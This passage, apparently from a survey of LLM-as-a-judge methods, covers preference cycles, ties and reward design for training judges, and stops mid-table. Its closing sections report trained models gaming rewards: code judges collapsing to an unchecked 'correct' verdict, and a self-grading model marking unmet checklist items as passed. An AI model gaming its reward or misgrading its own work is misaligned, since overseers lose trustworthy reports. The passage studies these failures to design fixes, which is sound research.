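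In a second test, the method ranked 30 models, and deleting cycles raised the correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking from 70.72% to 72.50%. AlpacaEval's ranking comes from a learned judge, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with human judgments. Hu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true order as the number of graphs grows. The proof assumes that a true order exists and that each judge's errors are independent, but the second assumption fails if the judges share a bias.

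Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, keep all the verdicts but give less weight to unreliable judges. They add a parameter σ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^((b − a)/σ))

If A leads by 1.1, the probability that a judge prefers A is 75% when σ = 1 and 63% when σ = 2. The method, BT-σ, estimates the strengths and every judge's σ together, without human labels. With eight small open models judging news summaries, it raised the average correlation with human scores from 49.4% to 50.5%. Judges with fewer cycles received more weight. The correlation of weight with consistency was about 90%, but with accuracy it was only 72%. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. It also needs the judges' probabilities, which are not available from many commercial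 models.

The same experiments suggest recording only the winner of each comparison, and ignoring the probability, when a single judge has many cycles. On summary coherence, this raised the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B from 44.8% to 51.4%. It did not help every judge, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse despite having many cycles.

### Filtering out cyclic data

A judge trained on another judge's verdicts can inherit its cyclic preferences. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this with ELSPR, which removes from the training data the comparisons that create cycles. Filtering reduced the share of answers in a cycle from 64.28% to 50.50%. Half are still in a cycle, though this is a strict measure. The filter needs no human labels, but it needs several answers to each question, with every pair compared.

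Huang and colleagues filter the evaluation data instead. GPT-5.2 wrote the four extra wordings of each question and checked that the meaning had not changed. Each judge then made 76,000 comparisons, giving 50 sets for each category of ten questions. The researchers kept the 25 sets with the fewest cycles and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to samples of 20. The table shows the average distance from Chatbot Arena's human ranking, where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse.

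| Comparisons used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original wordings only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All five wordings, no filter | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Fewest cycles, two wordings per question | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Fewest cycles, any question | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Filtering helped with both judges. With GPT-5, though, the gain disappeared when every question had to supply two wordings, which suggests that it came from dropping difficult questions rather than from choosing better wordings. Filtering can drop questions because the 25 sets it keeps can come from as few as five of the ten. Nearly all of GPT-5's gain was in the extraction and writing categories. On humanities questions, filtering made the ranking worse, raising the distance from 0.044 to 0.061. Keeping 25 sets was close to the best choice on this same test, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

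### Cycles as real preferences

All these remedies treat a cycle as an error to remove or average away. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) hold instead that a cycle can accurately describe what people want. Condorcet's paradox applies to voters as well as to criteria, so majority preferences can form a cycle even when every user is consistent. A judge that predicts those majorities correctly will also produce cyclic preferences.

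Munos and colleagues therefore replace the single score with a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Developers can start with a prompted language model and train it further on human choices. Because the model compares answers in pairs, it can represent a cycle. The theory requires the probabilities for A over B and B over A to add up to 1. A judge with order bias breaks this rule unless the developer averages its verdicts over both orders.

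Without scores, "the best answer" may not exist, so training needs a new target. Let P(π beats π′) be the average preference for policy π over policy π′ when each writes one answer. The target is the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the π that maximizes the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)

This defines a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference, and π* is its Nash equilibrium, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner.

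The perfect cycle works like rock-paper-scissors. A policy that always answers A loses every time to one that always answers C. Now consider a policy that gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, loses when it answers B, and wins when it answers C. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 50%. The same holds against B and C, and therefore against any mixture. If one answer beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, even if another answer has a higher Bradley-Terry score. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. If the judge compares every pair equally often, B has the most wins overall and therefore the highest score, but the equilibrium policy always answers A.

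Munos and colleagues compare this target with an ordinary reward by imagining three groups of people. The first group prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores B slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximizes the reward always answers B. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, that policy switches to always answering A. The equilibrium policy barely changes, giving A, B and C 35%, 35% and 30% of the time in the first case and 32%, 32% and 36% in the second.

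Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences. It reflects that diversity only on average, because it does not match each answer to the people who prefer it. A policy that could tell the groups apart would serve them better than one that picks answers at random.

Unlike average scores, win rates also ignore the size of a loss. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and one policy always writes answers of strength 0. A second policy writes answers of strength 1 70% of the time and of strength −10 the other 30%. The second policy has a much lower average strength, −2.3, but wins 51% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues treat such conflicts between average score and win rate as a weakness of reward models, but for a developer who worries about rare but terrible answers, they are a reason to keep the score.

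### Training towards the equilibrium

If each new policy only learned to beat the previous one, training could cycle forever. A policy that favored A would be replaced by one that favored C, then B, then A again. In many algorithms for such games, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, so developers would have to store every version of a large model.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by using a different opponent, a blend of the current and original policies. The current policy and the blend each generate an answer, and the reward is the preference model's probability that the current policy's answer is better. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the original. The researchers prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, but only for a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every answer.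 For language models they use an approximation, which they tested on summarizing online posts.

Researchers are still extending the approach. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that a related algorithm converges quickly when the preferences are close to a simple difference between scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies equilibrium training to image generators and adds a penalty that keeps each new policy close to the last one.

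A developer can also look for the equilibrium without training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples N answers to a prompt, has the judge compare them all, and calculates the best mixture of those answers. The number of comparisons grows with N². For 16 answers there are 120 pairs, or 240 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs 15 comparisons.

### Noise or disagreement

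Filtering is right if cycles are noise, but if they reflect real preferences, equilibrium training is the better choice. Yu and colleagues' human check of the data that ELSPR discarded gives some support to both views. The model's verdicts were consistent with human ones on 51.2% of the discarded data, compared with 80.6% of the rest, so the filter removed many doubtful labels. But the annotators also agreed with each other less often on the discarded data (34.4% compared with 52.6%), so some of those comparisons may have had no right answer. Removing them stops a new judge from learning arbitrary verdicts, but also leaves it with fewer examples of close or disputed cases. Training on the proportion of people who preferred each answer would keep those examples, but would require collecting several human votes per pair.

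For rankings of whole models, the evidence favors noise as the explanation for cycles. Huang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to comparisons on some questions and used them to predict comparisons on others. With both judges, these strengths predicted the new results slightly better than each pair's raw win rate did, even without filtering. If the models formed stable cycles, the raw win rates should have predicted better, because a single scale of strengths cannot represent a cycle. This test cannot rule out small cycles, because raw win rates for 190 pairs contain more noise than 20 strengths. It also does not cover cycles among individual answers, which can cancel out over many questions.

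The weakness of the equilibrium is that it treats the judge's errors as preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 65% of the time. If it prefers A to C 50.1% of the time, A beats both others and the equilibrium policy always answers A. If that last figure falls to 49.9%, there is a cycle, and the equilibrium policy answers C 57% of the time and A only 43%. A tiny error in one estimate changes most of the policy's answers, even though A's average win rate stays well above the others'. Always answering A would lose at most 50.1% of the time, so the developer gains almost nothing from the mixture. Munos and colleagues' example is stable because all three of its majorities are large. In training, the penalty for leaving the original policy makes such changes less abrupt.

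More careful optimization cannot correct a judge's errors. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* bounds how far the chosen mixture can fall short of the true equilibrium, and this bound grows with the error in the judge's estimated preferences.

The right treatment often depends on the type of question. If a question has one correct answer, a cycle among the responses must include a mistake, and a developer can safely repeat, average or discard the verdicts. For questions of taste, a cycle that persists across repeated calls with the responses in both orders may reflect real disagreement. It may also come from how the judge combines criteria, which would produce an equally stable cycle. Only human votes on the same three pairs can show whether people have the same cyclic preferences.

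## Telling a justified tie from a lost distinction

When a judge declares a tie between two answers, the tie is correct if the answers have the same content in different words, and reasonable if careful people cannot agree on a winner either. But if people reliably prefer one of the answers, the judge has missed a real difference.

An overall tie rate mixes these cases. Given 100 pairs of each kind, one judge might tie on 95 equivalent pairs, 50 borderline pairs and 5 clearly different pairs, while another ties on 50 of each. Both have a tie rate of 50%, but only the first is useful for telling answers apart.

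### Ignoring citations

Zhao and colleagues built TraceJudgeBench to separate these cases. The benchmark covers answers that display their sources, as answers from document-search systems often do. A list of source titles can make an answer look better supported than it is, so evaluators often tell judges to ignore citations. The benchmark tests whether a judge given that instruction can still recognize an answer that really is better supported.

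Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, where an answer must combine several facts, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports. The main types of pair are:

| Type of pair | Number | How the answers differ | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 400 | One adds source labels and repeats its evidence | Tie |
| Naturally occurring | 1,000 | Same final answer, but different display of sources | Usually a tie |
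| Borderline | 100 | The plain answer's reasoning is slightly more specific | A tie is reasonable |
| Moderate gap | 150 | Both final answers are correct, but the cited answer omits a supporting step | Plain answer |
| Correctness conflict | 150 | One final answer is wrong | Correct answer |

In one moderate-gap pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and both mention a group called the Mascogos. Only the plain answer includes the fact that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

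Two annotators checked the 100 moderate-gap pairs from HotpotQA without knowing the expected verdict. Both preferred the plain answer on 91 pairs and called the other nine ties. They both preferred the plain answer on only one of the borderline pairs. They also checked 200 of the naturally occurring pairs and agreed that 183 were equivalent.

The judges worked with five prompts of increasing strictness:

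1. No instruction: choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good.
2. Mild warning: do not prefer an answer merely because it looks well sourced.
3. Ignore citations: disregard source labels, length and polish unless they add necessary information.
4. Correctness first: compare correctness, then use completeness of support or specific reasoning to break ties.
5. Tie required: declare a tie if both final answers are correct, even if one has better support.

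With no instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons between equivalent HotpotQA answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Length does not explain GPT-5.5's preference, because it chose the shorter answer 99.5% of the time when the researchers added padding instead of citations. With a strict prompt, all three judges called every equivalent pair a tie.

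The same strictness made the judges miss real differences between answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer in the HotpotQA moderate-gap pairs. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

| Judge | No instruction | Mild warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% |
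| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

GPT-5.5's 2.0% is the most striking figure but not the best evidence, because the strictest prompt instructs the judge to call a tie on these pairs, and GPT-5.5 followed that instruction. The correctness-first prompt is a fairer test because it explicitly allows better support to break a tie. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing with that prompt, but Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma lost a lot. On the 50 FinQA pairs, DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time.

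Accuracy on plain errors stayed at 93% or more, so measuring it did not reveal this. But the figures for each judge (97.7% for GPT-5.5, 98.0% for Claude and 93.0% for DeepSeek) come from the two-step method described below, not from the strictest prompt.

The judges got the moderate-gap pairs right even without strict instructions, as the first column of the table shows. The bias mattered when the answers were otherwise close. On borderline pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited, less specific answer 50.5% of the time with no instruction. The mild warning reduced this to zero for all three commercial judges, and they still chose the better answer on at least 96.5% of moderate-gap comparisons. An evaluator could reasonably start with the mild warning, but should check it on equivalent pairs, where the bias was strongest.

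The evaluator can also recover some of the lost distinctions from existing verdicts. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude declared a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, but the annotators had judged only five of those pairs to be ties. The 42 pairs produced 57 tied verdicts across the two orders, so on 27 pairs Claude declared a tie in one order and chose the better answer in the other. Counting a win plus a tie as a win would leave Claude with 15 tied pairs and reduce DeepSeek's from 33 to nine.

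### Separating presentation from support

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, TRACE, calls the judge twice. In the first call, the judge turns each answer into a record with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning links, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles and citation formatting. In the second call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

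With this method, the five judges chose the better answer on 96.5 to 100% of moderate-gap comparisons, and the three commercial judges still called every equivalent pair a tie. The method uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

The recovery rate may overstate how well the method works. The researchers made the HotpotQA moderate-gap pairs by removing or weakening support, and the records have a field for missing support. As they acknowledge, much of the judging may therefore happen in the first call. Other kinds of gap, such as a confusing explanation, might be lost in the conversion into fields.

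A simpler precaution is to check the prompt for instructions that forbid the distinction the evaluator wants. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the correctness-first prompt for Claude on the FinQA pairs, Claude chose the better answer 91% of the time and never declared a tie. With a variant that required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude declared a tie every time.

### Coarse scores

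A judge that scores answers one at a time creates a tie whenever it gives two answers the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much these ties matter when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of pairs were tied, compared with 16% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, which left the choice between them to chance.

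Landesberg measures the value of the judge's choices by recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

Suppose the four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74. If the judge gives all four the same score, its recovery is zero. If it gives the first two the same top score, its choice averages 0.80 and its recovery is 37%.

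GPT-5's actual recovery was 21.0%. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones.

The same judge did much better when it compared two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the judge had given both answers the same score although the reference scores favored one. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that were missing from its scores.

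Pairwise judging is still not the safe choice everywhere. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once. Recovery from single scores also depended on the judge, ranging from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a sample of 500 prompts.

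Rescaling the scores does not break ties, because equal scores stay equal after conversion. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, their correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed. Adding answer length to the calibration broke many ties and raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points, but made the implied preferences less accurate.

Ties are especially common when a judge gives nearly everything a high score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate responses without a reference answer. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. On a ten-point scale, the share of ties fell to 27.1%. Adding points therefore helps, but a judge may leave most of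 the scale unused, as GPT-5 did when it gave only 20 of 101 possible scores.

### The mean instead of the most likely score

TrustJudge replaces the judge's most likely score with the mean of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, two answers both received a 4, but their means were 3.9 and 4.45. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the idea more broadly with four judges from 2024. The mean was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale. On those tied pairs, the mean was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B tied 35% of pairs, and its mean was right on 69% of those ties. Using a 99-point scale did not reduce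 GPT-4o's ties, which rose to 20% of pairs.

The mean's advantage shrinks if the judge reasons before scoring. Once the judge has written an argument for an 8, it puts nearly all the probability on 8, so the mean adds little information. On RewardBench, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's mean score rose from 72.7% with reasoning to 79.3% without it. These are old judges, and the researchers tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, so the result is a reason to test both ways rather than to avoid reasoning.

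When a provider does not reveal the judge's probabilities, an evaluator can sample several scores at temperature 1, which draws them in proportion to those probabilities, and average them. Averaging five scores for each of the two answers that received a 4 would separate them about 97% of the time.

The mean also separates answers that ought to tie, because two equivalent answers rarely have exactly the same mean. The tests above could not detect this problem, since every pair had a preferred answer. An evaluator who uses means therefore needs to set a minimum gap and treat any smaller difference as a tie.

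### Opposite verdicts in the two orders

A recorded tie may be two conflicting verdicts on the same pair, one for each order of presentation. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines such ties in relevance assessment, where the judge decides which of two passages better answers a search query. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had to choose a winner each time between two passages that human assessors had already given different grades.

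The judges tied on between 24% and 45% of pairs. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, they tied nearly a third of the time. When their two verdicts agreed, they were right 85 to 93% of the time.

On about 75% of the tied pairs, the judge gave its choice a probability above 95% in both presentation orders, even though the two choices contradicted each other. Its confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. Recording such a result as a tie makes order bias look like a judgment of equal quality.

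Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner, much as TrustJudge does, can recover some of these pairs. Suppose the judge prefers A with 95% probability when A comes first, but prefers B with 60% probability when B comes first. A's average is (95 + 40)/2 = 67.5%, so A wins. When Wang, Zhang and Choi did this with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties counted as half right. Averaging will probably help less with the pairs that Yu and colleagues describe. If the judge gives 97% to whichever passage comes first, each passage averages exactly 50%.

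Forcing a winner also makes a doubtful verdict look certain. In the same test, the squared error of the predictions rose from 0.240 to 0.265 when the researchers forced a winner, but fell to 0.222 when they kept the average preference as a number.

### What ties do in GRPO

In GRPO, the policy learns from differences between the rewards in a group, so ties remove information. Zhang and colleagues use two measures:

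- The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups.
- The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward.

In their example from earlier, with rewards of 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 54%. The group is not uniform, and GRPO can still learn from it. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, which gives these advantages:

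| Reward | Number of answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | +0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.56 |

Training mostly pushes the policy away from the worst answer.

A high tie rate does not always mean a weak signal. If the whole reward is one yes/no verdict, eight answers must tie in at least 12 of their 28 pairs (43%), which happens when four pass and four fail. That split also produces the largest update. If the answers differ only in being right or wrong, these ties are correct.

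A uniform group, by contrast, teaches the policy nothing. The same reasoning shows what happens when a developer adds a constant judge score c to another reward x, such as the result of a program's tests:

advantage = ((x + c) − (mean of x + c)) / (standard deviation of x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

The constant cancels, whether it is 0.1 or 1. If the developer multiplies x by a positive constant, that multiplier also cancels, because it scales the numerator and the standard deviation by the same factor. A judge that gives every answer in a group the same score therefore adds nothing to training, however high the score.

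A nearly constant judge can be worse than a constant one if its score is the only reward. Suppose it gives seven answers 1.0 and the eighth 0.9. GRPO then gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero. If the 0.9 was a random error, that small error causes a large update.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) encountered a nearly constant judge in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained one model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model used to write code. Half the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by the reasoning's benefit, which is the frozen model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

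When Qwen2.5-7B supplied the quality score, it gave the maximum to 573 of 600 logged samples. If the score is always 1, the second half of the reward is just the benefit. The success rate without reasoning is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels, leaving only the frozen model's success with the reasoning, measured twice.

The results fit this calculation. The policy trained with the judge solved about 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% for one trained on test results alone. A policy trained with a scoring model that had learned to rank sound reasoning above flawed versions of it solved 54.9%. The scoring model may also have been better in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from ties. Training can also cause a judge whose scores varied at the start to give every answer the same score.

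### Fewer ties do not guarantee a better policy

The obvious response is to give the judge a finer scale. Zhang and colleagues compared yes/no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion of a rubric. They trained two small policies with two judges on medical and scientific questions, then had a stronger model grade the results on two tests in each field. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniform-group rate in seven, and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

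The researchers also varied the order of verdict and critique, and had the judge assess all the criteria in one call instead of separately. Together the results show how loosely ties and policy quality are connected:

| Change to the judge | Judge | Settings with more ties | Comparisons with a better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings instead of yes/no | GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Ratings instead of yes/no | Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
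| Verdict before critique | GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 (2 equal) |
| Verdict before critique | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, ratings reduced ties but usually produced a worse policy, while putting the verdict first increased ties and produced a better policy every time. Removing the critique raised GPT-OSS-20B's tie rate on medical questions from 34.8% to 69.4% and the share of uniform groups from 6.2% to 38.8%, but the trained policy's test scores hardly changed (0.261 and 0.262 on one test, 0.321 and 0.323 on the other).

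Many differences in policy scores are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the tie rates for the critique and one-call experiments come from the first 80 steps of a single run. Even so, the pattern is enough to show that measuring tie rate can't replace testing the trained policy. A tie-breaking score helps only if it usually favors the better answer.

More accurate judgments did not reliably train better policies either. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge mentioned earlier, was less accurate with ratings than with yes/no verdicts but usually trained a better policy with them. Ratings made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four settings, yet the policy it trained was usually worse. Part of this mismatch may come from how accuracy was measured. A yes/no verdict is either right or wrong, but a rating one point away from the reference gets 90% credit, so the two accuracies are not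 strictly comparable.

With a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, ratings did better on three of four tests, and judging all the criteria in one call did better on two. The one-call method needs far fewer calls for a long rubric, but it can produce many more ties. On science questions, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's tie rate from 32.5% to 57.0% with one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% with the other.

Judges can also improve answers without being used to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues had two judges score complete answers from 0 to 100 against a rubric and keep the best. This beat writing a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points when choosing among four answers and 17.2 points when choosing among 40. The judges saw the same rubric as the final grader, an advantage that GPT-5 did not have in Landesberg's test. One round of revision with a judge's feedback also helped in all eight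 settings. Using the judge to select partial answers as the policy wrote them was less dependable, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse on science questions this way than when it wrote a single answer.

### Measuring ties on known pairs

An evaluator can find out what a judge's ties mean by testing it on pairs whose status people have already settled:

1. Build equivalent pairs by changing only features that the judge should ignore, such as source labels or formatting. Build clearly different pairs by removing a step or fact that matters, and add some natural pairs in which one answer is better. For borderline pairs, use answers that differ only slightly in detail. About 100 pairs of each kind is a workable start.
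2. Have at least two people label every pair without knowing how it was made. Sort the pairs by these labels, not by the intended difference. Nine of TraceJudgeBench's 100 moderate gaps turned out to be ties.
3. Run the judge on each pair in both orders, with the exact prompt and scoring method it will use. Identical answers are not enough to test for order bias. Claude and DeepSeek declared a tie on every identical pair, but the order affected their verdicts when one answer had citations.
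4. For each kind of pair, report how often the better answer wins, how often the worse one wins, how often the judge declares a tie, and how often its verdicts conflict between orders. On equivalent pairs, any winner is an error. On clearly different pairs, any tie is a lost distinction. On borderline pairs, compare the judge's ties with people's.
5. If the judge gives mean scores or probabilities, use the equivalent pairs to set the minimum gap. If 95% of them differ by less than 0.3 points, count smaller gaps as ties, then check how many of the clearly different pairs still have the right winner.
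6. Repeat the test whenever the prompt changes, including when the change is meant to remove a bias.

Five ties in 100 clearly different pairs are compatible with a true tie rate anywhere from 2% to 11%, so detecting small differences in tie rate between prompts takes more pairs.

The clearly different pairs should also be about as close in quality as the answers the judge will compare in use. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set of four, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at choosing among the original answers. For a judge that will supply rewards, the best pairs come from the policy's own answers to the same prompt.

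## Training a judge without collapse into one verdict

Developers can train a judge with reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts that match a known label. If giving the same verdict every time earns more reward on average than the judge's best guesses, training teaches the judge to do that, even if it could have learned to tell the answers apart.

### Rewards that make one verdict the best bet

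Suppose a pairwise judge earns 1 for picking the better answer, 0 for picking the worse one, and 0.6 for declaring a tie. If it assigns a 55% probability to A being better, picking A earns 0.55 on average, so it should declare a tie. A judge whose confidence never exceeds 60% should always declare a tie. Many judges start training with confidence that low, and the tie reward can keep them from improving. A judge that has stopped picking winners gets no feedback on its picks, so it never becomes accurate enough to earn more by picking than by declaring a tie.

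A penalty for wrong verdicts works the same way. Let a correct verdict earn 1, a wrong one cost λ, and abstaining earn t. A judge that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from giving a verdict, so abstaining pays when

p < (t + λ) / (1 + λ)

If a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns nothing, the judge should abstain when its confidence is below 50%. Raising the penalty for a wrong verdict to 4 points raises that threshold to 80%.

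A verifier that gives scores from 0 to 1 can collapse to a constant score. Suppose training penalizes the squared distance between the verifier's score v and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a share q of the answers is correct and the verifier cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, its expected penalty is q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v², which is lowest at v = q. With half the answers correct, a constant score of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while a constant score of 0 or 1 has an expected penalty of 0.5. The constant score q is calibrated, but it cannot be used to rank answers.

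The incentive to improve on a constant prediction can be weak. If 80% of answers are correct, a verifier that always predicts 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.16. If it learns to split the answers into two equal groups, one 90% correct and the other 70%, and predicts those rates, its error falls only to 0.15.

The developer could instead reward only confident scores. A verifier that labels every answer "correct" would then receive a reward of 0.8 on the same answers, more than a verifier that examines each answer but is right only 75% of the time.

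### A verdict that pays without proof

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge short Python functions under a reward of this kind. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed amount b with no check, as it would on a buggy program whose tests miss the bug. A verdict of "buggy" had to include an input meant to make the function fail, and earned r if the function failed on that input and nothing otherwise. If a fraction p of the model's inputs make buggy programs fail, reporting a bug in a buggy program earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is that the model keeps reporting bugs only if pr is greater than b.

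The experiments trained two small code judges, with one run each at most settings. When pr was 0.95 times b, both collapsed to the verdict "correct" and recognized at most 3% of buggy programs. When pr was twice b, both kept reporting bugs and still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct. At three times b, those shares fell to 45% and 52%, because the higher reward had shifted the errors from missed bugs to false reports of bugs.

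This happens because training on one kind of program also changes the judge's verdicts on the other. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from the training set. After ten steps, the judge recognized 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% when the set included correct ones. By step 30, it called every correct program buggy.

The same study tested abstention with a model that solves grade-school math problems. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time. It scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. By the formula above, abstaining should score higher than answering once λ exceeds p/(1 − p), which is about 2.3 here. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up almost always abstaining in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering in one run, although this was also above the threshold. A judge with an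 "unsure" verdict has the same choice as this solver.

Bottman and Oblomkov explain such survivals as a race. The sure verdict spreads at first, but the model's other verdicts also become more accurate, and the model recovers if those verdicts become worthwhile before they disappear. Logic puzzles, in which the model had to say whether a statement follows from given rules, provide better evidence. With pr at 0.95 times b, all four runs lost most of their honest verdicts and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four runs collapsed in a control where rewards were assigned at random at the original success rate, regardless of whether the model's proof was valid, so improving didn't increase the reward.

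A developer can therefore start with a high reward for the harder verdict and lower it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, three runs that began by rewarding only proven verdicts ended 78–82% honest after the reward was lowered, compared with 20–47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start.

Collapse also does not always destroy a model's ability to judge. In ten collapsed models, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could still separate the two kinds of puzzle. Given a random puzzle of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly 92–99% of the time.

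### A model that grades its own answers

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a single 7-billion-parameter model write responses and grade them. Each prompt had a checklist of items such as "Does the response contain exactly three bullet points?", and the reward grew with the share of items that the model marked yes. A response that meets three of five items scores 0.6. The model can raise that to 1 by writing a response that meets all five, or by wrongly marking the other two yes. Since the same weights do both jobs, training can reward either change.

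Dash and colleagues measured the result on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the model's own reward rose, a failure they call always-yes collapse.

Poor grading alone probably does not explain the fall. When the starting model, a weak grader, was kept fixed, the policy's accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. Accuracy fell when the grader was trained along with the policy. With GPT-OSS-20B as a separate grader, accuracy reached 82.4% in 200 steps.

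Dash and colleagues combine several stabilizers:

- **Repeated votes.** The model grades each checklist item several times, which reduces noise.
- **Labeled examples.** The model also trains as a grader on items with known answers, which anchor its idea of a pass.
- **Replayed examples.** It trains on grading its own recent responses, using its votes as labels. An item counts as a yes if at least 75% of votes say yes and as a no if at most 37.5% do. With eight votes, that means six or more for a yes and three or fewer for a no, and the method discards items with four or five.
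- **A penalty on yes votes.** If a response fails any item on its checklist, the penalty lowers the model's tendency to say yes to that response's items.

| Training | IFEval accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.89% |
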